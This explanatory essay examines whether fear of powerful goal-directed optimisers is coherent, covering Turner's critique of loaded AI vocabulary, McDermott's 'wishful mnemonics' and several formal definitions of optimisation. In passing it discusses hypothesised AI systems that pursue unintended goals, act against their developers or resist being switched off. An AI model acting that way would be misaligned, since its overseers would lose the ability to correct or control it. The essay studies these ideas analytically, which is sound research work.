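# Is it coherent to fear powerful goal-directed optimisers?

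## What is claimed about powerful optimisers, and why do some call the claim confused?

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an *optimiser* is a process that makes outcomes scoring high on some target more likely than they would otherwise be. The target can be anything that gives outcomes a score, such as profit, points in a game or the number of surviving offspring. Many people who worry about AI argue that a powerful enough optimiser will do great damage unless its target matches human wishes almost exactly, and that nobody knows how to write such a target down. Critics, some of whom work on AI safety themselves, reply that "optimiser" and related terms are too loosely defined to support this conclusion, and that people who fear optimisers often cannot say what they are afraid of.

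### Targets, proxies and goals

Suppose a company runs a telephone helpline to solve callers' problems. Solving them is its *true objective*, the thing it actually wants. Solved problems are hard to count, so the managers record how long each operator's calls last, assuming that good operators are quick. Call length is a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the true objective. Every month the managers dismiss the operators with the longest calls and hire replacements at random.

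After a year the average call is much shorter, partly because some operators are good at the job and partly because others cut off anyone with a difficult problem. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target.

The monthly dismissals are an optimiser. They make short calls more common, and would do so even if no operator had heard of the rule. The operators may or may not be optimisers themselves. One survivor may talk fast and never think about the clock. Another may watch the clock and do whatever shortens calls, such as transferring the caller or pretending that the line has failed. If the managers forbid transfers, this operator will find some other trick. The clock-watcher's behaviour is *goal-directed*, meaning that an observer can predict it well by assuming that the operator chooses actions for their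 effect on a goal. The fast talker may have the same record without having short calls as a goal.

The AI systems in dispute are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. To train one, a program runs the network on examples, scores its outputs with a formula, adjusts each number slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. In *reinforcement learning*, the score is called the *reward* and depends on how the network's actions turn out.

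Training is therefore an optimiser in the same sense as the monthly dismissals, but that doesn't mean the trained network is one. The network may have ended up with something like the clock-watcher's goal, or with a large set of habits that happened to score well, and nobody can tell which from the training score alone. Much of the disagreement over the word "optimisation" comes from writers who switch from discussing training to discussing the trained system without saying so.

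### The worry in its plain form

The LessWrong post *optimization and ai risk* gives a short version of the claim. (LessWrong is a web forum where people have worked out many of the arguments about AI risk.) On this account, optimisers do not have to be conscious. Evolution is one, and it produced complex multicellular life. A person or system's ability to optimise in the real world corresponds to its intelligence, money or power. The post uses this idea to connect two dangers that people often discuss separately, *misalignment* and *misuse*. In misalignment, an AI system pursues something its makers did not want. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In misuse, such as an AI-assisted coup, the people giving the orders are the ones who optimise too strongly.

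The post gives two reasons for thinking that too much optimisation is generally bad. The first is that you are unlikely to choose a world that somebody else has strongly optimised, which is why people do not want to live in dictatorships. The second is that even people optimising for their own goals should be wary, because human goals are often odd and inconsistent. The first reason needs no theory of optimisation, since it applies to any powerful party with different preferences. The second depends on some idea of how much optimisation is too much, and the post is vague about this because it gives no way to compare amounts of intelligence, money and power, which are different things.

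A stronger version of the claim, called *value fragility*, is that pursuing slightly altered human values hard enough gives an outcome with little or no human value. On the helpline, a poor proxy annoys some callers. According to the fragility claim, with enough *optimisation pressure* (how strongly a process concentrates outcomes on high scores), almost nothing of the original purpose would survive.

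### Turner's list

In February 2024 Alex Turner published a post, *Dreams of AI alignment*, attacking the vocabulary people use to state such claims. Turner works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) and had been writing on LessWrong since 2018. His title echoes "Dreams of AI Design", an older essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, warned against using suggestive names to give meaning to nonsense. Turner (2024) complains that the community that read and admired this warning went on to ignore it, and he includes himself in this criticism.

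The post lists about twenty suspect terms and phrases. For several of them Turner notes what the word wrongly suggests. Five cases, put in plain words:

| Term | What the word suggests | What an engineer can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Something the system likes and will seek | A number that training uses to adjust the network |
| Agent | A thing with a will of its own | A network that came out of reinforcement learning |
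| Objective | Whatever governs the system's choices | The formula that scores outputs during training |
| Outer optimizer | An intention behind the training, and a sense that more of it is better | The training procedure |
| Optimal | The best possible behaviour | Behaviour that further training has stopped changing |

The row on reward matters most. Turner writes that "reward optimizes the AI, but AI probably won't optimize the reward". Similarly, the dismissals at the helpline determine who is left on the staff, but the managers learn little from this about whether the remaining staff think about call length. Anyone who reads "reward" in its everyday sense will move from a fact about training to a conclusion about what the trained system wants without noticing the inference.

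Turner's list also includes "optimization pressure", which it does not explain, and "utility", the score that an idealised decision-maker tries to raise. He does not want people to give up all these words, and he grants that some are useful and some are necessary for talking to other researchers. He advises people to replace them with longer, more literal phrases, at least in private thought, and not to trust the community's concepts or Turner himself without checking.

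### McDermott's memo

Turner takes the diagnosis from a memo nearly fifty years older, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) ridiculed the bad habits of AI research. According to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, a programmer who later summarised the memo, McDermott admitted to having these habits himself. One of them was the "wishful mnemonic", which meant naming a piece of a program after what its author would like it to do.

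In the passages Turner quotes, McDermott doesn't object to programmers naming things by their purpose. A name such as SORT does no harm when the task is well understood and there are many ways to carry it out. But nobody has yet written a program that understands, and AI researchers hope to come closer to writing the first. A researcher who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND therefore assumes what the program was supposed to show. McDermott says such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, the researcher most of all.

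McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Alternatively, the researcher could name the loop after what the code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. That name makes it clear that the theory is that finding intersections in networks of nodes amounts to understanding, and other people can say whether they believe it. Another of McDermott's examples was GOAL. He wrote that a programmer who types it can feel enormous power at their fingertips, but that this feeling is an illusion.

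McDermott ended his paper by saying that most AI workers were responsible people who did good work despite the pitfalls.

Other writers have since repeated the complaint. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell found wishful mnemonics throughout modern AI. One of her examples is a remark by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis about the "goal" of AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. She also pointed out that researchers name their tests after the skills they hope the tests measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of describing AI in human terms, cites McDermott through Mitchell and recommends saying that a system's output contains an answer instead of saying that the system knows it.

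The philosophers and AI researchers LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coined "glosslighting" for the related practice of using a technical term for its familiar associations while keeping a narrow definition to fall back on. Their discussion of "agent" applies directly to the dispute about optimisers. In everyday and philosophical use, an agent is an autonomous, goal-directed entity that can deliberate and form intentions, but in technical use, they write, it is typically a program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps with a reward signal or a loop. A speaker can use the everyday meaning to impress an audience and switch to the technical one when somebody objects. They do not assume that anyone intends to deceive, and they accept that "agent" has a respectable technical history.

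McDermott and Mitchell worried about names that make programs look cleverer than they are. Turner makes the same objection to people who fear AI, whose vocabulary may make a trained network look more purposeful than anyone has shown it to be. LaCroix and colleagues think the vocabulary encourages both errors, and they say that speculation about superintelligent machines turning against people rests on it. They assert that last connection more than they demonstrate it. Demonstrating it would require taking a particular argument for AI risk, replacing the suspect words as McDermott recommended, and finding that the argument no longer works.

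### "Word games", and a footnote

Besides the claim about misleading names, Turner's post makes a much stronger one, that "subtle word games" account for much of the argument that AI poses an accident risk. *Accident risk* here means harm from AI systems that do something nobody intended, rather than harm from people misusing AI. One commenter agreed that many of the terms are suggestive but denied that the case for risk depends on them, since showing that terms are suggestive is not much evidence that the case depends on them. Turner replied that the essay was not meant to support the stronger claim, which was a separate belief of his. The list of terms is therefore a reason to recheck the arguments, but it does not show how many of them would fail.

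The comment thread contains one attempt at such a check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had written a scenario in which an AI system trained by reinforcement learning acts against its developers. One commenter argued that her reasoning relies heavily on the word "reward", and that without it she would find it harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals for the system. Another replied that the argument would still stand if "reward" were replaced throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". They did not settle the matter, but they were disagreeing about a specific argument and had a specific substitution to try on it.

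Turner discusses the best-known target of the charge of confusion, the optimiser itself, in a footnote. He asks how often someone has said that they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", are not sure what exactly these are, and so are going to work on "deconfusion", local slang for research that tries to make a muddled concept clear. He finds something weird in this but says he cannot quite identify it. Readers in the thread took him to mean that it is strange to be worried when the argument for worry depends on something so fuzzy.

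The footnote contains a suspicion but no argument for it. One obvious argument is that somebody who cannot say what a goal-directed optimiser is would seem unable to say whether any existing system is one, or whether anyone is likely to build one. Whether it can still be reasonable to fear such a thing is a separate question, which the commenters discussed at length.

### The reply in three steps

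One commenter replied to Turner that optimization is "a real, meaningful thing to fear", and gave a three-step argument without quoting a definition.

*People do not understand human values, and may not even understand how to find them out.* Hardly anyone would claim to have a complete account of what people value, or an agreed method for finding one. For the argument to work, this ignorance must also matter for building AI. Parents bring up children and legislators write laws without a finished theory of value, so much depends on whether AI developers would need more than a rough understanding of human values.

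*A goal that people encode may therefore be a bad one for anything powerful to pursue.* The commenter extends this to "meta-goals". Instead of listing values, developers might tell a system to discover what people want and then do it, but they could get that instruction wrong too. The commenter says only that people should be "highly open to the idea" that the goal would be bad. To get from a goal that may be slightly wrong to a disaster, one has to explain why a small error should do more harm when a system pursues the goal more strongly. The step also assumes that developers encode goals at all. They write down a training score, and Turner's point about reward was that the trained network need not adopt that score as its goal. The step therefore depends on whether trained AI systems will turn out to be goal-directed optimisers, and it leaves that question open.

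*Strong optimisation breaks weak safety assumptions.* The commenter calls this the most important part and speaks of "security assumptions", in a broad sense that has little to do with crime or espionage. Somebody who writes a word processor assumes that the computer has an input device and that the program has the right permissions, perhaps without ever thinking to write this down. A *safety assumption* is, similarly, something that must stay true for a system to be safe. The helpline managers assumed that operators would not hang up on people to improve their figures, and this held well enough until the managers began dismissing staff over call length.

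The commenter adds that this is why a "security mindset", roughly the habit of looking for ways a design could fail, is useful even to someone who does not think of a powerful AI as an enemy in war. It is unclear whether developers can keep the precautions without the idea of an enemy, whether real AI systems break such assumptions when their developers optimise them harder, and whether optimising less strongly would avoid this. All of this also assumes that "strong" optimisation has a definite meaning, and the commenter does not say how to measure that strength.

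## What makes something an optimiser, and can its strength be measured?

The claim that strong optimisation breaks weak safety assumptions needs a definition of "strong", and several researchers have tried to provide one. Some measure how unlikely a result was. Others look at how a system recovers from disturbance, treat optimising power as a quantity that can rise or fall, or ask how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour.

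Three familiar examples help test these definitions. A thermostat switches on a heater when a room is too cold. A chess program considers many possible moves and plays one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but hardly anyone would call it an optimiser, so a definition that includes it is probably wrong.

### Counting bits

The oldest of these proposals comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs an order of preference over the possible outcomes and a way of measuring how large any set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. You count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the harder it would be to do as well by accident. A logarithm turns the share into bits:

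bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the best one. One outcome in 1,024 is that good, and 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, so the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. Reaching the second-best outcome would count as 9 bits, an outcome halfway down the list as 1 bit, and the worst outcome as 0 bits.

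This measure depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes are equally likely. If the best outcome would have happened half the time anyway, reaching it counts as only 1 bit of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, therefore assumes a default distribution, which someone has to choose. This distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

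If an unheated room's temperature were equally likely to be in any of 16 one-degree bands, a thermostat that kept it in the right band would exert 4 bits of optimisation. A chess program that beats a good player exerts far more, because random legal moves would almost never win. Unfortunately, the bottle cap also scores very high, because water molecules that could go anywhere would almost never all be inside the bottle.

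Yudkowsky adds a condition that rules out the bottle cap. On his view, we should treat something as an optimiser only if this shortens our description of what it does, and only if no better description avoids the idea of optimisation. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. A bottle cap is likewise easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Yudkowsky points out that this condition depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as if it were a machine with moving parts, without needing to think of the human as pursuing anything.

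Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, was uncomfortable with this solution, since a program can be easy to predict from its source code and still be optimising. He also gave the harder example of his own liver, which is difficult to describe simply and keeps him alive to earn money. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. Filan wanted a definition based on a system's inner workings, so that someone could tell whether a program optimises by inspecting it before running it. In a later review of the post, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

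Filan later found a counterexample in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances. Defining optimisation as getting a better result than would have happened without you therefore implies that he is not optimising to win, although he plainly is. One commenter was less sure, arguing that someone who wanted only for their side to win would be making a mistake by not letting Shin play.

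Counting bits also doesn't measure how hard the process worked. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a landscape with a single hill to an equally large one with many. Finding the highest point is intuitively more impressive in the second landscape, but it counts for the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, and that difficulty depends on who is searching. Another commenter distinguished "power", which shows in the results, from "effort", the resources used in the search, and noted that people sometimes call effort "pressure". A developer who trains a network for twice as long has put in more effort, but we can't tell from the training time alone how many bits that added.

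### Coming back after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint focuses more on how a system reaches its final state than on how improbable that state is. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

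One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. You can overwrite the guess while the program is running and it will still reach the same answer, perhaps after more steps. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you did this. A team of builders is similar, because they will rebuild walls that you remove overnight. Moving billiard balls fail the test, since nudging one changes where they come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in whatever new orbit you push it into.

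The bottle cap is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. A thermostat qualifies if you include the room and the heater, since the temperature recovers after someone briefly opens a window. A chess program qualifies if you include its board and a weaker opponent. If you put one of its pieces on a bad square, it will usually still work its way towards a win, although it can't recover if it loses too much material.

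A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets Flint's definition. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If you add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball will get there even when someone puts up a barrier, so the system with the robot optimises more strongly. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, lists such simple attractors among the difficult cases for a definition, because people are usually interested in optimisation that is somehow surprising or impressive.

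The robot and the ball also differ in what Flint calls *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley instead, whereas no tiny change would make gravity do that. You can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial, and a chess program by reversing the sign of its scores, after which it will try to lose. This property is useful in AI systems, but also worrying, because a small mistake can direct the same competence at a different goal.

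Flint's definition gives no single number for strength. A system can withstand large disturbances of one sort and fail under a tiny one of another, as the robot would if somebody cut a wire. It is also unclear how small the target set must be, and whether leaving out just one of the starting states would be enough.

The definition also applies to whole systems. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Some systems divide neatly into an optimiser and the thing it acts on, such as a robot and the vase it is moving, but a tree does not. This makes it harder to say whether a particular neural network is an optimiser, because the answer may depend on what surrounds it.

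### Selecting and steering

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimiser" for two activities that they should distinguish. In *selection*, a process produces complete candidates, evaluates them and keeps a good one. Training a neural network is selection, because only the final version matters. In *control*, a system acts in the world, and every step affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile does this, since it cannot fly ten routes and keep the best. On the helpline, the managers select among operators, while the clock-watching operator controls each call as it happens.

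Measuring selection is fairly objective because the candidates and the score are given, and you can compare the final choice with a random one. Measuring control is less objective because only one path ever happens. To say how small a target a guided missile hit, you have to imagine the paths it didn't take and decide how an "unoptimised" missile would have flown. You may also have to guess the goal, since a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it.

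A bottle cap neither selects among options nor steers toward an outcome. A thermostat steers the temperature but doesn't search through options. A chess program does both, because it examines many possible continuations to select each move and gets only one chance to steer each real game. Its search can only be as good as its model of the game, so if it misjudges positions, it may choose the move it scores highest and still lose.

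Some definitions count only systems that search. "Risks from Learned Optimization", an influential paper on trained systems that optimise for goals of their own, gives one that Demski quotes: an optimiser is "internally searching through a search space" for whatever scores high on an objective it explicitly represents. This includes the chess program but excludes the thermostat and the bottle cap. It is closer to the definition by inner workings that Filan had asked for, but it gives no way to recognise a search or an objective among a trained system's many adjustable numbers.

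Demski worries that defining optimisers by search leaves out too much. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent search, and an AI system might likewise steer powerfully towards a bad result without planning it. He has not formalised his own distinction and says he is probably still somewhat confused about it.

### Optimising power as a dial

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, needed a definition that they could use in proofs. For them an optimiser is a mathematical map with three inputs. These are a number *k*, zero or larger, for optimising power, a target that gives every state of the world a score, and a starting distribution, meaning the probability of each state before any optimising. The output is a new probability for each state. The map must meet four conditions:

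1. When *k* is zero, the probabilities stay as they were.
2. Raising *k* never lowers the expected score, which is the average weighted by probability.
3. As *k* grows without limit, the system becomes practically certain to score above any level you name short of the maximum.
4. As *k* grows without limit, the expected score approaches the maximum.

Conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent if scores have both an upper and a lower limit. Without an upper limit, a process that almost always produces worthless states could meet condition 4 through a tiny chance of ever better ones, but it would not meet condition 3.

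One map that meets the conditions is the *Boltzmann optimiser*. It multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* (about 2.718) to the power of *k* times its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p(x) is the starting probability of state x and g(x) is its score, then for a finite set of states:

new probability of x = p(x) × e^(k × g(x)) ÷ [the sum of p(y) × e^(k × g(y)) over all states y]

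If one of the same 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 1 and the rest score 0, the high-scoring outcome has a probability of about 0.1% at *k* = 0. This rises to 13% at *k* = 5, 52% at *k* = 7 and 96% at *k* = 10. The other outcomes become rare, but their probability never reaches zero.

Unlike bits, *k* does not measure strength on a common scale, so one optimiser's *k* cannot be compared with another's. Cross and colleagues also describe an optimiser that puts all the probability on a single best state as soon as *k* is above zero. At *k* = 0.001, it already optimises more than the Boltzmann optimiser does at *k* = 10. Even within the Boltzmann formula, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling *k*, so the number means little without a fixed scale for the scores. This does not affect Cross and colleagues' theorems about slightly wrong goals, which concern what happens as *k*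 grows without limit.

The definition also doesn't help much in sorting objects into optimisers and non-optimisers. It describes a family of processes, covering any target and any *k*, whereas a thermostat has one kind of target and a heater of limited strength. You could imagine a series of better and better thermostats that fits the definition. A chess program comes closer, because programmers can change its target and give it more time to search, although extra search does not strictly guarantee a better average result. A bottle cap has no comparable strength to increase.

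### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal and the assumption that it mostly acts well for that goal. They start with even odds between the two, calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description, and update the odds by Bayes' rule.

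A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a curve. A bottle cap is presumably a device too. The thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Game-playing programs are at the agent end. Orseau and colleagues' example is the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. By this test it looks strongly like an agent, even though it does no search and would fail the definition that Demski quoted.

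The test of this calculation used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and coloured balloons. When the triangle moved in circles for 25 steps, the calculation classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about a thousand to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36, because that balloon was hard to get to.

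In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. If the observer allowed for agents that occasionally change their goals, the triangle was overwhelmingly more likely to be an agent than a device. Otherwise, a device explained the path better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer's assumptions in this way, and they call it subjective.

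MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree of goal-directedness. (Matt MacDermott is not the Drew McDermott of the 1976 memo.) In their main example a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and walks towards it 80% of the time. The measurement goes as follows:

1. Write down a possible goal, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
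2. For every level of success a mouse could have, imagine one that reaches exactly this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Pick the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here it also walks towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compare its predictions with those of a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability given to what the real mouse did.

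The imaginary mouse gets −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, so the real mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that wandered at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the method measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

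MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying all the points by the same number doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. In a small grid experiment, they found that perfect behaviour scored lower when they made the goal area larger, because a larger area is easier to reach by luck.

A bottle cap can do only one thing, so it scores 0. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores 0.69 for each decision, like the perfect mouse. The scores of separate decisions add up, so a chess program that chose among 30 moves at each of 40 turns could score at most about 136, while a thermostat that made one decision a minute could reach nearly 1,000 in a day. The thermostat's higher score is more reasonable if the score is read as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as the amount of evidence that a system is directed at a goal. Watching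 a thermostat for a day gives you plenty of evidence that it is directed at a temperature, but none about how clever or dangerous it is.

The result depends heavily on what you decide to measure. If you allow goals about a system's own actions, anything that behaves in a fixed way counts as perfectly goal-directed towards behaving that way. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. But if you leave out something the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

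The score also covers only the situations in which you watched the system. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out each move from the rules and the other looks it up in a table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program adapts and keeps playing well, while the second loses to almost anyone. Shah argues that calling something goal-directed should help you predict what it will do in new circumstances. People who worry about AI make this kind of prediction when they say that a system will resist being switched off.

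### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that such measurements only show how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with altered versions of the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that is wandering about. If the mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, we can't tell from its movements whether it wanted to get there. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives 0 when there is no cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that situation, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.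 MacDermott and colleagues also say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The experimenter can still test for the goal by putting the cheese back and observing the mouse again.

Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a tennis player who wants to win may play exactly like one who wants to win by a certain margin. If there are two mice, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, so the model of a single decision-maker no longer fits. Methods from game theory can replace it, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

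Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. However, the networks only classified data points, so they contained no plans to find. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success with a language model navigating a grid. They could decode the approximate positions that the model represented for itself and the goal.

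The central claim, that the answer depends on the observer's choices, is harder to dispute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) also argues that agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, but concludes that a basic science of agency has to take this into account. Speed depends on a frame too. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track, and observers who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Similarly, anyone who accepts the goal, the variables and the situation in the mouse example can check that the answer is 0.19.

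An observer also doesn't always need to know the goal exactly. Changing the kind of cheese or hiding it would rule out some possible goals, though never all of them. Someone who fears that an AI system will resist being switched off mainly needs to know what it will do when a person reaches for the switch, and several descriptions of its goal may give the same prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings, but they would rather put agents in realistic simulations and observe their behaviour.

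### What the observer has to supply

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Bottle cap | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable results, in bits | A few bits | Many bits | Many bits, but a simpler description excludes it | Order of preference, baseline |
| Return after disturbance | Yes, with its room | Yes, with board and opponent | No | Edge of the system, target states, which disturbances count |
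| Power *k* | Only as one of a series | Roughly | No | Target, starting probabilities, scale of scores |
| Goal as a predictor | Borderline or yes | Yes | No | Possible goals, what to measure, rival explanations |

"Optimiser" therefore has several definite meanings. They mostly give the same answer for the chess program and the bottle cap, but different answers for the thermostat. The measures based on them are not interchangeable either, so showing that a system is highly goal-directed in MacDermott and colleagues' sense does not show that it can bring about improbable outcomes in the wider world.

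The observer's choices also have to come before the result. Otherwise the observer could say that any system was aiming at exactly what happened, and even a stone would count as a perfect optimiser for staying where it is.

In AI, the goal and baseline needed to measure optimisation are easiest to choose for training. The developers have written down the score and can compare the trained network with an untrained one, so a claim that they optimised harder can be quite exact. Once the network is acting in the world, somebody has to propose a goal for it and decide what would have happened without it. A claim that the network itself is a strong optimiser depends on both choices, so other people can test it only if they know what was chosen.

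## Can it be reasonable to fear something that is poorly defined?

Researchers have defined "optimiser" exactly in several ways, but most people who worry about optimisers have none of these definitions in mind. Critics who call these people confused may be making any of three complaints. The first is that the word is too vague for anyone to say which things it covers. The second is that it has associations nobody has justified, as when a programmer names a loop UNDERSTAND. The third is that there is no evidence that the kind of optimiser people fear exists or ever will.

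People often conflate complaints about vagueness, loaded words and missing evidence, but each needs a different answer. A definition or a few clear cases can deal with vagueness. If an argument seems to depend on a word's associations, you can remove the word and see whether the argument still holds. Only investigation can supply missing evidence.

### The chair and the dragon

The sharpest version of the charge comes from a comment on Turner's post *Dreams of AI alignment*. The commenter tried to explain what Turner had found weird about people who fear "goal-directed optimizers" and hope to define them later. The commenter's explanation was that these people lack enough evidence that the phrase refers to a natural kind of thing that only needs a proper definition. It may just be a loose idea that is useful in some situations, in which case trying to "deconfuse" it would be like trying to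 deconfuse the concept of a chair.

The commenter also imagined someone pointing at a spot on a blank map and confidently declaring that there is a dragon there. This person admits they don't know exactly what a dragon is and have never seen one, but promises to clear things up by thinking very hard and classifying the probable subspecies. If pressed, they may say that humans have some dragon-like features, that dragons are powerful, so other creatures will tend to become dragons, and that with so many creatures in the world, at least one is bound to. These are parodies of real arguments about AI, such as the claim that humans pursue goals, so machines could too.

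The two comparisons illustrate different problems. "Chair" is vague, since it is hard to say whether a tree stump or a beanbag counts, but chairs exist, and someone who can't define a chair is still right to duck when one is thrown at them. Dragons are much easier to define, and a zoologist could recognise one from the description "a huge flying reptile that breathes fire". The reason we don't fear dragons is that there aren't any. If goal-directed optimisers are like chairs, it can be sensible to worry about them without a definition, but if they are like dragons, defining them won't make the worry any more sensible.

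Another commenter replied that AI agents already pursue goals in the ordinary sense of the word, "perhaps rather stupidly", although these goals are instructions that people give them in plain language. If so, we already know something about AI systems that pursue goals. However, these agents are very different from a system that effectively pursues, in every context, a goal that nobody trained or told it to pursue. The commenter suggested that the critic may have doubted only this second kind of system.

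The same commenter thought that worrying about something unclear is odd only to a degree. You can hardly worry about a thing if you have no idea what it is, but the worry becomes less strange as you learn to say more about it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, for example, Shah describes a concern about long-term goal-directed behaviour and admits that it is unclear which behaviour counts. A system that searches for the action scoring highest on some measure of goodness usually seems goal-directed, but not if the measure is whether the action's name begins with the letter A. Many humans are goal-directed although their brains contain no such built-in measure. Shah can therefore say more about the worry than the person with the map can, by giving both clear and awkward cases.

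### Worried and confused at the same time

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written a lot about decision theory, answered Turner by asking what else people were supposed to feel. The LessWrong community took the concept of goal-directed optimisers from academic work, including expected utility theory, in which an idealised agent always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Dai pointed out that decision theory has been a foundation of economics for decades, so it clearly describes something real, but that it also has open problems. People can therefore be worried because the theory has threatening implications for future AI, and confused because it is unfinished.

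People were right to fear the plague long before anyone could say what it was, which is a good answer to the complaint that powerful optimisers are too poorly defined to fear. But people had seen the plague kill, and nobody has seen an AI system cause the kind of catastrophe in dispute. The success of decision theory in economics is some evidence that people and firms behave roughly like the idealised agent, but it is much weaker evidence that trained neural networks do.

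Someone in the thread put a similar point to Dai, suggesting that a "not weird" response would be to say that the idea may not be the best way to think about trained networks, keep it at the back of one's mind, and work on other problems. Dai agreed for current and near-future systems but had separate reasons for expecting goal-directed optimisers in the longer run.

Even a perfect definition would not remove the need for such reasons. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) took up Dennett's view of goals as predictions and argued that people should ask how much sense it makes to treat an AI system as an agent, rather than whether it really is one. Shah mostly agreed, but replied that this could not be the foundation of an argument for AI risk. In such arguments, a system does something new after its release, and this leads to human extinction. If "agent" only means that attributing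 goals has predicted the system's behaviour so far, we still need a reason to expect the predictions to hold in a situation that nobody has observed.

Shah thought the answer would have to come from somewhere else, such as how the system works inside, trends in experiments, or the kinds of solution that training tends to find. jbkjr answered, and Shah agreed, that the definition at least makes clear what to look for, namely whatever would make goal-based predictions carry over to new situations.

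### Does the case depend on the words?

Loaded words can do harm even when the danger is real, because they can lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao compares much of the popular discussion of AI to navigating with old maps marked "here be dragons". A sailor who trusts such a map is right that the sea is dangerous, but may pack magic weapons and spell books when the actual risks are storms and sharks.

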